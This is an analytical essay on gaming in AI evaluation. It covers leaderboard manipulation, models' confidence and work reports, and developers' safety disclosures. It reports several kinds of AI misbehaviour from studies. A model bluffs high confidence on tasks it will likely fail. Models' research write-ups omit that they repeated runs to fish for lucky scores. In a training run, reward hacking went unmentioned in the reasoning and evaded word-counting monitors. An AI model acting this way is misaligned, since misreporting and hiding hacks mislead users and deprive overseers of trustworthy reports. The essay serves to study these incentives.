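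The results depend on three main assumptions about scores. First, a better model scores higher for the same effort. Second, each additional unit of effort raises the score by no more than the previous one, and scores eventually level off. Third, the extra effort a weaker model needs to match a stronger one does not shrink as the target score rises.

Chen and colleagues prove that the ranking is correct if the developers reach a pure equilibrium, in which each chooses a fixed amount of effort rather than randomizing. Suppose a weaker model ranked above a stronger one. The stronger model's developer could take the higher place with no more additional effort than the weaker model's developer would save by giving it up. If the place is worth that effort to the weaker model's developer, the stronger model's developer would also find it worthwhile and would take it, so the original ranking could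 not be an equilibrium.

Nobody games the benchmark in this equilibrium. The developer of the worst model has no reason to make an effort that leaves it in last place. The developer just above can then stay ahead without any effort, and the same reasoning continues up to first place. The equilibrium therefore exists only if, for every model below the top,

cost of overtaking the next model up ≥ extra reward for the higher place.

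If this condition fails for even one pair of neighbors, there is no pure equilibrium. It is most likely to fail when one place brings a much larger reward than the next, as in a winner-take-all contest. (The paper's discussion twice attributes the failure to small or flat rewards, but its theorem implies the opposite.) The condition is also likely to fail when models have almost equal scores. Chen and colleagues give the example of old benchmarks where all the leading models do well.

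Suppose first place is worth 10 more than second, and the developer of a weaker model can overtake an idle rival at a cost of 3. It will do so, and the rival will then spend a little to regain the lead. The two keep outspending each other until the weaker model's developer gives up. The rival then stops spending because it no longer needs to, which gives the weaker model's developer a reason to start again.

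The developers can reach an equilibrium only if each keeps the other guessing. Chen and colleagues do not study this case, but a simple version has an exact solution. Suppose that the better model starts h points ahead, that each extra point costs either developer 1, and that first place is worth V. If h is less than V, then

chance that the better model ranks first = ½ × (1 + (h/V)²),

and the two developers spend V − h between them on average. With V = 10 and h = 3, each makes no effort 30% of the time. Otherwise, the developer with the better model adds anything up to 7 points, and the other adds anything from 3 to 10.

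| Better model's lead, h, when V = 10 | Chance that it ranks first | Combined effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% | 9 |
| 3 | 54.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 62.5% | 5 |
| 9 | 90.5% | 1 |
| 10 or more | 100% | 0 |

On average, the developers never spend more on gaming than first place is worth. Even with this limit, the ranking is little more reliable than a coin toss when the better model's lead is small compared with the prize.

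### Training every model before the test

A leaderboard's designer can remove the incentive to game by making it harder for one model to overtake another. In tune-before-test, the evaluator trains every model on the same amount of material from the benchmark's subject before testing it. Further training then raises a model's score only slightly, because the model is already close to its best possible score.

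Chen and colleagues prove that enough of this training restores the equilibrium in which nobody games the leaderboard and the ranking is correct. The evaluator must commit to the amount before developers choose how much effort to make. Any larger amount also works, so the evaluator needs only the smallest amount that makes every overtaking attempt unprofitable.

The researchers estimated the effect using five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open-weight models, on Winogrande, a test of common sense. They treated larger models as better. A developer needed only 18 extra training steps to change the ranking when the evaluator did no tuning, but at least 384,668 when the evaluator trained every model for 3,000 steps.

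The number rises so steeply because larger models learn faster from the same training. In the fitted curves, a model's log-odds score rises in proportion to the logarithm of its training. If a stronger model's score rises three times as fast as a weaker one's, doubling the stronger model's training multiplies the training the weaker one needs to match it by about eight. A little tuning may therefore be enough to remove the incentive. Chen and colleagues calculate that about four steps would do so in the hardest case if a higher place were worth 1,000 steps of training to a developer.

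The figure of 384,668 is an extrapolation, because the models in the experiment received at most 3,000 steps. The theory also leaves out noise in the scores and assumes that developers know how good their rivals' models are. The evaluator must be able to train every model, so developers of private models would have to give it access. Tuning also costs money and changes what the test measures, since a model that learns quickly during the evaluation may not perform best without extra training.

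### When test questions leak into training

The race in that model depends on rewards for rank. Developers may instead gain a little from every extra point, for example because customers compare scores. The contest then works like the signal-jamming model, except that even the first point of inflation may cost too much to be worthwhile. If each point by which a developer outscores its rivals' average is worth b, and inflating its score by x points costs kx + cx²/2, it will choose

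x = (b − k)/c if b is greater than k, and x = 0 otherwise.

This game always has a pure equilibrium. Either nobody inflates scores, or everyone inflates them by the same amount and the ranking stays correct.

One way to inflate a score is contamination, which means letting test questions into the training data. In *GAPERON*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) also treat contamination as a game and argue that the field currently rewards it. They built a set of French and English language models at Inria, a French research institute, and at first chose training data for the quality of its writing. The resulting models wrote well but lagged behind others on benchmarks.

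The researchers then deliberately trained some of the models on benchmark questions. These models reached competitive scores, even on benchmarks left out of the training data, and the quality of their writing fell only moderately. But even when benchmark questions made up 75% of the final training mix, the models outperformed comparable open models only by a reasonable margin.

Developers can also contaminate a model by accident. Godey and colleagues found that software filters that select high-quality web pages tend to rate leaked benchmark questions very highly, so a developer that filters its data more strictly may train on more test questions. This makes k small or even negative in the simple game above, because the developer would have to spend money to avoid inflating its score.

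Developers that use different filters and data would inflate their scores by different amounts, so the order might not survive.

### Entering the same model twice

A developer can also gain by openly entering several copies of a model. Each added copy gives the developer another chance of a lucky score, and its contests can slightly raise or lower other models' scores. Hays and colleagues prove that the first effect outweighs the second if the model has a reasonable chance of winning and there are enough models and votes.

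If ten developers have equally good models, each has a 10% chance of first place. If one developer enters ten copies of its model while the others enter one each, its chance rises to 10/19, or about 53%.

The proof assumes that all votes are honest and that Arena's statistical model is exactly right, so the problem comes only from the limited number of votes. In simulations based on Arena's scores from January 2026, some models gained seven or more places from one extra copy. The gains were larger on specialized leaderboards with 30 or fewer votes per pair of models. Models with many close rivals also gained more, because a small rise in score moved them above several others.

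Hays and colleagues propose requiring developers to rank their own models. If voters scored a model higher than one its developer had ranked above it, the leaderboard would reduce the higher score to match the lower one.

Under the present rules, the developer of the two identical copies that scored 1,052 and 1,069 can take credit for the higher score. Under the proposal, it must first say which copy is better. If it names the one that scores 1,069, that copy keeps its score; otherwise, both receive 1,052. Since the copies are identical, the developer can only guess, so its best score averages 1,060.5, the same as it would expect from entering the model once.

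This works without the leaderboard having to detect copies, which a developer could disguise with tiny changes. If developers rank their models truthfully, the rule also never increases the largest error in the scores. But they may have reasons not to. Suppose a developer has a strong private model and a slightly weaker open-weight model that could win the open-weight category. It may rank the open-weight model first so that an unlucky score for the private model cannot lower the open-weight model's score. Applying the rule separately within each category solves this problem.

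### How many tests a developer has to rig

Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many tests in a suite a developer would have to train on to reach first place. They did this for each model on a leaderboard, assuming that training on a test would give the model a perfect score on that test without changing its other results. The table shows the number for the median model on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

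| How the leaderboard combines results | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Majority of head-to-head results | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Average win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Average scores are easy to rig because a large gain on one test counts in full. If a model averages 60% across the 57 subjects and the leader averages 70%, the model is 570 points behind in total. Suppose it scores 40% on its worst subjects. Training on one of those tests until it scores 100% gains it 60 points, so doing this for ten subjects is enough to pass the leader. If models are ranked by average win rate instead, the gain from a subject depends only on how many rivals the model overtakes there, however much its score rises.

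These figures describe typical models, most of which start well behind the leader. Strong contenders need to do much less. On MMLU, 14% of the models could reach first place by training on five subjects or fewer when ranked by average score, and 5% could do so when ranked by average win rate. Gordienko and colleagues also prove that, for rankings by average win rate, no efficient method is likely to find the smallest set of tests in every case. This offers little protection, because standard software solved the real cases.

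A ranking rule that makes one kind of gaming harder can still allow another. When there are no ties, ranking by average win rate produces the same order as the Borda count, a voting system that gives candidates points based on their place on each ballot. Fleisig and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry model shares the Borda count's known weaknesses, including that adding irrelevant candidates can change the winner.

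Researchers tested three attacks on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. Dishonest votes, copies of chosen rival models and questions that suit one model could each lift a model by as many as 15 to 20 places. The last two together lifted one model by 45 places. Moving up two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. The researchers did not test the attacks on the live leaderboard, but they found that the effort needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of votes. A similar move on a leaderboard with 5 million votes might therefore take up to 100,000 votes.

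### Narrowing gaps at the top

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) found that Arena's models are becoming harder to separate. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the gap between first and tenth place shrank by 53%, the gap between first and twentieth by 61%, and the gap between first and fiftieth by 66%. The number of developers with a model within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Developers also tended to improve most in the categories where they were furthest behind.

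In the contest between two developers, a smaller lead takes less spending to overtake. If the lead h fell from 3 to 1.5 while the value of first place V stayed at 10, the developers would spend 8.5 instead of 7, and the better model's chance of ranking first would fall from 54.5% to 51.1%. But that chance depends on h/V, so the ranking would be no less reliable if V also halved.

First place on a leaderboard may be losing value. Raman and colleagues examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models. The effective number of developers whose models people used, a measure that gives more weight to developers with larger shares of traffic, rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. If more users are willing to choose a model in fifth or tenth place, a developer has less to gain from reaching the top. However, OpenRouter covers only part of the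 market, and the researchers do not claim that leaderboards caused the change.

### Hidden tests

If developers do not know what a test will contain, they cannot train for it specifically. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) shows that this uncertainty can also lead them to train for useful skills that the evaluator has never thought of. Developers have no reason to work on anything outside a fixed, published list of tasks, but if the evaluator secretly draws one task at random from a private collection, they have to prepare for everything they think might be in it.

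A score from one task is very noisy, so a practical leaderboard has to use more. But developers learn from every task they see. In the model of Truong and colleagues, the limit on how far developers' training can drift from what society needs grows with

tasks revealed / (tasks revealed + all relevant tasks).

Suppose there are 1,000 relevant tasks. If the evaluator uses 50 per round, this fraction reaches one half after 20 rounds. With 10 tasks per round it takes 100 rounds, but the variance of the noise in each score is about five times as high. The only lasting solution is to keep adding tasks that cover skills the earlier ones missed. *The Benchmark Ceiling* recommends a similar compromise, in which evaluators keep the current questions secret but publish their procedures.

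Hidden tests may also measure the wrong thing. In the simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, replacing public tests with hidden ones brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks but moved them further apart on the other three. One of the three tested clinical reasoning. Its public version mainly measured knowledge, but its hidden version gave more weight to general reasoning, which developers had already improved to do well on other benchmarks. Scores rose, but the models were no more useful to people who needed clinical knowledge.

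This happened only because the simulation gave the hidden tests a different mix of skills from the public ones. When the mix was the same, there was no consistent effect. The result is a hypothesis about real leaderboards, as the paper says, but it gives evaluators a reason to check whether their hidden questions match the mix of skills in the published description.

### Whether gaming is bounded on leaderboards

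The value of a high rank and the difficulty of reaching it limit how much effort goes into gaming a leaderboard. Readers' distrust does not seem to limit it. Researchers keep consulting rankings they distrust, partly because colleagues and reviewers use them too, so a high rank is still worth having. None of these studies measured whether gaming fell after *The Leaderboard Illusion* drew attention to it.

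How much gaming distorts a ranking depends on the method. A model that gains 20 points by luck may rise five places, but 20 points corresponds to a win rate of only 53% against an equally good model. A user who trusts the ranking loses little, although the developer may gain a lot of publicity. Training on Arena data is more serious, because a gain of 200 points could make a mediocre model look like one of the best. Readers could correct for that only if developers disclosed their training data.

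Leaderboards are probably still informative about large differences between models. A lead of several hundred points on a board with millions of votes is hard to get by luck or by copying a model. The order of the top few models is much less informative, particularly on specialized boards with few votes.

This evidence best supports the view that rules determine how much there is to gain from gaming. Publishing every private score, making developers rank their own models and training all models before a test would each change that gain without requiring readers to become more skeptical. But the support comes mostly from proofs and simulations. No leaderboard has yet tested such a rule as rigorously as the Gujarat experiment tested its new system for auditors.

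## What AI models report about themselves

An AI model can state how confident it is in an answer, write out its reasoning, or summarize the work it has done. Users who lack the time or skill to check the work may have to rely on these reports, which a model can produce without winning votes or passing a test.

### Who the sender is

On a leaderboard, the sender is the developer, which chooses what to enter and profits from a high rank. A model's report about itself has three possible senders. The first is the model, which writes the report. The second is the training process, in which graders scored the model's outputs and an algorithm made high-scoring outputs more likely. The third is the developer, which chose the training and earns money if users believe the report.

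A developer whose models overclaim can lose customers. Concern for reputation can restrain the model's own reports only if the model takes account of what happens after the current conversation. Training can inflate those reports even if it doesn't, much as faking spread through simulated populations of animals that did no planning. If graders prefer confident answers and can't always tell when the confidence is unjustified, training will make the model sound more confident.

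In the honesty condition, a sender resisted exaggerating because it would lose future trust. If training grades each report separately, that loss never enters the grade, so only a penalty at the time of grading can discourage exaggeration. Suppose an overconfident report gains G points if the grader misses the problem and loses P points if the grader catches it, which happens with probability d. Training then favors overconfidence if

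(1 − d)G > dP.

If G and P are equal, the grader has to catch at least half of the overconfident reports to prevent this. If P is nine times G, catching one in ten is enough.

### The Confidence Game

Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, study a model that does look ahead. In each of two periods, a user can do a task herself or pay an AI agent to do it. The agent knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports either high or low confidence. It earns the same fee whether it succeeds or fails.

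In the experimental version, a finished task is worth 1 to the user, the effort of doing it herself subtracts 0.5, and the fee is 0.1. She should therefore delegate if the agent has at least a 60% chance of success. The agent succeeds at 85% of easy tasks and 15% of hard ones.

The user is unsure whether the agent is honest and whether it is able. An honest agent always reports truthfully, while a strategic one reports whatever will earn it the most. For an able agent, 80% of tasks are easy, compared with 20% for a less able one. A single report can make the user more sure that the agent is honest but less sure that it is able. Suppose she is 70% sure that the agent is honest and 50% sure that it is able, and expects every strategic agent to report high confidence. A report of low confidence then proves that the agent is honest, but it leaves her only 20% sure that it is able.

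Arghal and colleagues summarize the agent's reputation in a trust index, which gives the odds that a high report comes from an easy task and not from a strategic agent bluffing about a hard one. If h is the user's belief that the agent is honest and a is the share of tasks she expects it to find easy, the index starts at

a / ((1 − h)(1 − a)).

With h = 0.7 and a = 0.5, the index is 3.3, above the cutoff of 1.8, and a high report implies a 69% chance of success even if every strategic agent bluffs. With h = 0.3, the index is 1.4, below the cutoff, and the chance is only 56%, so the user does the task herself.

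In the second period, the agent no longer needs to protect its reputation, so a strategic agent will always report high confidence if that could win it the task. Honest reporting by every agent is not an equilibrium in the first period either. If every agent were honest, a high report would always mean an easy task, and the user would blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent could then report high confidence on a hard task without harming its reputation. Manipulators in Benabou and Laroque's model similarly avoid detection because honest people also make mistakes.

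How often strategic agents bluff in the first period depends on their reputation and on how much they value the current fee relative to the next one. A bluff about a hard task fails 85% of the time. If a failure means losing the next fee, bluffing every time is worthwhile when the agent values the current fee at more than 85% of the next one. The table shows the bluffing rates that the paper's formulas imply when the user delegates only after a high report.

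| User's belief that agent is honest | User's belief that agent is able | Trust index | Hard tasks a patient agent bluffs about | Hard tasks an impatient agent bluffs about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2.0 | 65% | 100% |
| 70% | 50% | 3.3 | 33% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 5.4 | 93% | 100% |
| 90% | 50% | 10.0 | 100% | 100% |

In the bottom row, the agent's reputation is so good that it would survive a failure, so the agent has no reason to limit its bluffing. In the middle two rows, patient agents bluff just often enough that a failure leaves the user undecided about whether to trust them again. In the top row, patient agents have to bluff more often, because otherwise a low report would be too weak as evidence of honesty to win the user's trust.

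Patience affects bluffing only by putting an agent above or below the threshold of 0.85. Below it, making the agent more patient makes the user more forgiving but doesn't reduce bluffing. In the middle two rows, she forgives a failure 61% of the time if the current fee is worth a third of the next one, but only 4% of the time if it is worth 0.82 of the next one. Similarly, the cost of faking in the faking game changed how often buyers trusted a pass but not how often developers faked one.

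An agent can also under-report, by reporting low confidence on an easy task. This can benefit the agent only if the user takes low confidence to be at least as good a sign of an easy task as high confidence. Honest agents always report high confidence on easy tasks, so this can happen only if strategic agents outnumber honest ones. Arghal and colleagues prove that under-reporting therefore requires h to be below 50%, whatever the fee or the value of the task.

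In those equilibria, strategic agents report low confidence on every easy task and high confidence on some of the hard ones. If the user delegates only after a low report, a high report lets the agent avoid a task it would probably fail. The user never finds out, because she sees how the agent performs only when she delegates.

### A language model as the agent

Arghal and colleagues then put a language model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's place. They told it that it was a strategic, high-ability agent and gave it its true chance of success on each task, so it could not be overconfident by mistake. They asked for about 4,000 reports, covering 25 combinations of the user's beliefs and four levels of patience.

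The model reported high confidence on 98% of the easy tasks and 56% of the hard ones, even though it had information that it would probably fail the hard ones. The table compares its bluffing on hard tasks with the equilibrium.

| | Patient agent: predicted | Patient agent: model | Impatient agent: predicted | Impatient agent: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation would survive a failure | 100% | 59% | 100% | 75% |
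| Reputation would not survive a failure | 57% | 56% | 100% | 69% |

For patient agents in the bottom row, the predicted average is close to the model's partly by coincidence. The predicted rates range from 14% to 93%, depending on what the user believes, while the model's rates range only from 52% to 62%.

The model bluffed less than the theory predicts because it underestimated how much the user trusted it. Before choosing each report, it had to state what it expected to earn from either choice. When it expected to earn more from one report, it chose that report 95% of the time. But its estimates were too low. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model put the chance of delegation at 68% on average. When no outcome could damage its reputation, it expected to earn only 44% of the next fee.

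These results come from one model that was told it was strategic and paid for winning work, so they don't show how often AI assistants bluff in ordinary use, where developers usually tell them to be honest. The bluffing rate also depends on the prompt. It was lowest when the model was asked to work out its earnings first, and 86% with a simpler prompt. Arghal and colleagues point out that a company could therefore increase bluffing through instructions that users never see.

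The incentives also distorted the model's reports on real questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. On multiple-choice mathematics problems outside the game, its average confidence was 82%, and it was right 73% of the time. Inside the game, its overconfidence rose from about 10 percentage points to 19. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. On average, it was 28.5 points more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones outside the game, but only 13.9 points more confident inside it.

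### What a skeptical user can recover

A user who took the model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest agent, averaged over the beliefs in the experiment. Arghal and colleagues attribute about 29% of this loss to misplaced trust, which a user could avoid if she knew how often the model bluffed. They attribute the other 71% to destroyed information, which she could not recover by being more skeptical.

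An example shows why skepticism recovers so little. Suppose a user has 100 tasks, and half of them are easy for the agent. An honest agent would report high confidence on the 50 easy ones. Each is worth an average of 0.75 to her if she delegates it and 0.5 if she does it herself, so delegating all 50 would gain her 12.5. An agent that bluffed at the measured rate would report high confidence on about 49 easy tasks and 28 hard ones. It would succeed at 59.6% of these 77 tasks, just below the 60% she needs for delegation to be worthwhile. A trusting user would delegate them all and lose 0.3, leaving her 12.8 worse off than with an honest agent. A user who knew the bluffing rate would delegate none and gain nothing, so she would avoid only 0.3 of that 12.8 loss.

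The share of the loss that comes from destroyed information rises with the user's trust, from 59% when she is 10% sure that the agent is honest to 95% when she is 90% sure. It rises because a user who expects most agents to be honest would delegate after a high report anyway, so knowing how strategic agents behave changes few of her decisions.

Having more able agents reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. If every agent is strategic, the trusting user loses 562% of the possible gain when no agent is able and 36% when all are. She is better off without an agent unless at least 64% of agents are able.

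### An expert and a quack

Competition between models may produce more honest reports. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) studies a judge who hears from two speakers and has to choose one. One speaker is an expert who knows the answer and the other is a quack who knows nothing about it, but the judge doesn't know which is which. Each speaker wants only to be chosen. In one application, a person compares answers from two chatbots, either to train them or to decide which to use. One chatbot has the information needed to answer, and the other can only produce something plausible.

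Suppose the true answer is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 1. The judge has her own estimate, which is off by at most 0.5, so she can rule out a speaker whose answer is more than 0.5 from it. The expert gives the true answer and always passes this check. The quack has to guess, and passes only if the guess happens to fall within 0.5 of the judge's estimate.

In the equilibrium that is best for the judge, she tends to choose the speaker with the more extreme answer when both answers pass. If she tossed a coin instead, the quack would do best by giving moderate answers, because an answer of 0 passes half the time and an answer of 1 only a quarter of the time. Favoring extreme answers cancels this advantage, so the quack guesses evenly across the whole range. The expert tells the truth, because exaggerating would risk failing the check.

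If the judge's estimate is off by up to ε, she chooses the quack with probability

½ × (ε − ε²/3).

This is about 5% when ε is 0.1, 21% when it is 0.5, and 33% when it is 1. Hörner and Onuchic prove that she could not do better even by committing in advance to a more elaborate procedure, such as a debate.

The expert stays honest here because giving the true answer can only improve its chance of beating the quack, whereas strategic agents in the Confidence Game bluff because an agent that admits a task is hard loses its fee. The judge also has her own information about every answer, while the user in the Confidence Game learns nothing about an agent's performance until she has paid.

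In the model, a chatbot without the right information is the quack, and it always invents an answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. In the basic version, its invented answers have the same distribution as true ones, so the two look the same as a group. If some answers are more common than others, or the judge already favors one speaker, the quack avoids extreme answers and moves towards what the judge finds plausible. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as a theory of why chatbots make up agreeable answers.

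The result also depends on how the judge chooses between two plausible answers. Hörner and Onuchic cite evidence that people's ratings of chatbots reward answers that match what they already believe. These raters bring back the incentive to give safe answers, which the judge's preference for extreme ones was supposed to remove. The judge also benefits from the fact that exactly one speaker knows the truth. If neither chatbot knew it, she would still have to choose one.

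### What models say about their own work

A model that completes a long task usually reports what it did. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Epoch AI, a research organization, could compare such reports with the work itself. They asked Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a method of training language models as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips.

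Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method did not help. But both models' write-ups implied success. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances at a lucky score. Developers did much the same when they tested many private versions of a model on Arena and published the best one.

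Both models' working notes show they recognized that the repeats would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing and only for some of the results, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Newer models did something similar. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did not disclose that it had based its method on the human one, which was probably in its training data.

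The problem with these write-ups was what they left out; Owen and Bye note that they were not directly untrue. Models seem to choose between lying and omission partly according to what others can check. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had language models play senders and receivers in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. The receiver could pay to check some of the claims, and the sender faced a penalty if a reliable check proved it wrong. As the researchers changed what the receiver could check, senders shifted between inventing checkable facts, exaggerating uncheckable ones and leaving things out. These models were describing applicants and cars, not themselves, but a model writing up a research project has the same choices.

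The Epoch researchers don't know whether the models intended to mislead anyone, and suggest they may instead have been confused or behaving incoherently. Either way, the write-ups would mislead a reader. Avoiding this meant checking each result by hand, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

### When training reaches the reasoning

The researchers could tell that the models understood the effect of the repeats because the models had written it down. Many models reason in writing before they answer, and the people who supervise them often read this reasoning for signs of cheating. The reasoning is a useful signal partly because nobody rewards the model for making it look good.

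That changed in one Google training run, when a penalty meant to stop reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to require. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

| | Change during training |
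|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of all hacks |

If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the signs of hacking in the solutions did, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone who monitored this model by counting suspicious words would still have concluded that its behavior was improving.

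In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's explanation. Both runs were small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The reasoning in the run with the pressure remained informative, since it still mentioned almost two thirds of the hacks at the end. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the episode as an example of why Google does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

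Training can make reasoning misleading even when it does not penalize mentioning cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with open models that learned to cheat during training. When the researchers added a common penalty that discourages a model from drifting too far from how it originally wrote, the models still learned to cheat, but their reasoning described genuinely solving the problem. Possibly the original models would have reasoned this way, so the penalty preserved the honest-sounding text while the behavior changed.

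In both cases, the signal became less reliable although nobody set out to deceive its readers. Readers also couldn't have discouraged the change by becoming more skeptical, because the grades used in training didn't depend on whether anyone trusted the signal.

### Rewarding admissions separately

A developer that wants honest reports can grade them separately from the task. Suppose a model has cheated on a task and then has to report how it did the work. Admitting the cheating would cost it L points of reward for the task. A second grader gives H points to any report it accepts as honest. It rejects false denials with probability d and true admissions with probability f. Training then favors admitting the truth if

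H(d − f) > L.

If the second grader rejects 30% of false denials and 10% of true admissions, the reward for honesty (H) has to be more than five times the reward at risk (L). But if the developer promises not to take away the task reward, L is zero, and any positive H is enough as long as the grader rejects false denials more often than true admissions.

That promise is another example of commitment, and it is hard to keep for the same reason as before. When a model admits to cheating, the developer will want to stop rewarding the cheating. If it uses the admission to do so, L is no longer zero and training favors denial again. Keeping the promise means rewarding the cheating as much as if nobody knew about it. Separate rewards can therefore make reports more informative without reducing cheating.

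The second grader must also catch false admissions. If it accepts every admission, a model can earn H by confessing to everything, and its confessions then carry no information. Rewarding honesty also can't make a model admit a mistake it hasn't detected.

The same separation matters for reports of confidence. Like the scientist advising on flood barriers, a model rewarded by the Brier score may still exaggerate if it gains from the user's decision. Suppose a user delegates whenever the reported chance of success is at least 60%, and the model earns a reward of 0.1 for each task it wins. A model with a true chance of 55% can win the task by exaggerating by 5 points. If the maximum reward for accuracy is M, this lowers its expected accuracy reward by 0.05² × M, so M must be more than 40 to deter it, or 400 times the reward for winning the task. For a model with a true chance of 59%, M must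 be more than 1,000. No accuracy reward is large enough to deter every model just below the cutoff, so it is better to stop rewarding the model for winning the task.

### Whether trust restrains these reports

A model that reasons about its reputation may bluff less to avoid losing trust. In the Confidence Game experiment, the model bluffed less than was profitable when its reputation was secure, apparently because it overestimated the risk to its reputation. A model with a better understanding of its users would bluff more in that position, so greater capability could make models' reports less honest.

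Where training shapes the reports directly, users' distrust can improve them only by influencing the developer. Users have to notice that a model overclaims, and the developer has to lose money, or expect to, and then change how it trains the next model. Each step can fail. Users see failures only on tasks they delegate, and in the Epoch test it took experts to find what the write-ups had omitted. Overconfidence may also win a developer more business than it loses, since users who give a model more work pay for more usage.

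Users can correct for some of the inflation by recording how often the model's answers are right. In the mathematics test, answers given with at least 90% confidence were right 87% of the time outside the game but only 74% of the time inside it. A user who kept such a record could learn to read "at least 90%" as 74%. She still couldn't tell which of those answers were wrong, and her record would be out of date once the developer retrained the model.

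## Public assessments of AI risk

Developers publish safety reports about their models, researchers state how likely they think a disaster is, and forecasting sites publish probabilities for what AI will do by a given year. These events are rare or far off, so a speaker's track record forms slowly. The audience may also not know whether a speaker gains by exaggerating or downplaying the danger.

### Slow records and unknown motives

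If one forecaster puts the chance of an AI disaster at 1% a year and another puts it at 10%, each year without a disaster multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. A reader who starts out trusting them equally would need 31 such years to become 95% sure that the first is right. If the forecasts were 0.1% and 1%, this would take about 325 years. A disaster would multiply the odds in favor of the more worried forecaster by ten, but that evidence would come too late to help anyone prepare.

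With such delays, reputation does little to keep developers honest. In the earlier example of the honesty condition, a delay of 30 periods would reduce the largest gain a developer turns down from 4.5 to about 0.2.

Readers could still correct for a bias if they knew its direction. Suppose they know that a developer shifts its danger rating by 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and it publishes a rating of 50. A reader who knows that the developer exaggerates danger will infer 40, and one who knows that it plays danger down will infer 60. A reader who doesn't know the developer's incentives can't tell which is right. The same report can also divide readers, since those who suspect hype will infer 40 and those who suspect a cover-up will infer 60.

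### Do developers understate the danger?

A developer that admits its model is dangerous may face new rules, delays and lost customers. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that a developer could understate the risks of models it uses only internally if no outsider can check. It argues that the incentive to mislead is weak, because California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they assess and reduce such risks. Regulators can use that record against a developer if its claims are false, but someone first has to discover this, which is difficult when outsiders never see the model.

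A developer can also mislead readers without stating anything false. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which an organization discloses information or meets formal targets that make it look safe without making it safer.

Developers also revise their safety frameworks, which describe how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments in twelve developers' frameworks through twelve revisions and compared the changes with the developers' own accounts of them. Those accounts failed to identify 64% of the material changes. The figure falls to 30% if naming the commitment, or its general type, counts as identifying the change even when the account doesn't say how the commitment changed.

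About three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened or removed them. The developers' accounts missed 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. For every 100 changes, the accounts therefore identified 22 or 23 of roughly 75 weakenings and 12 of roughly 25 strengthenings. A reader who relied on them would think weakenings outnumbered strengthenings by about two to one, when the true ratio was about three to one.

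These percentages are approximate because an AI model did the first round of coding and only Zhu coded the changes by hand. Developers could easily close the gap by publishing marked-up copies that show every edit, as Anthropic already does for its main framework.

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, quit and published an essay saying that AI companies are not "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He blamed a culture of rushing from one launch to the next rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. If Robinson is right, readers could trust even an honest safety report too much, because its writers had too little time to look for problems.

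### Do developers exaggerate it?

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, makes the opposite accusation, that warnings of extinction can advertise a product's power. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) examined what the two companies stood to gain when their chief executives called for regulation and independent testing in September 2026. Both companies expected to go public. Analysts and former officials thought the companies were also seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction distracts from present dangers such as military AI.

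The companies replied that their actions matched their words. Anthropic said it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

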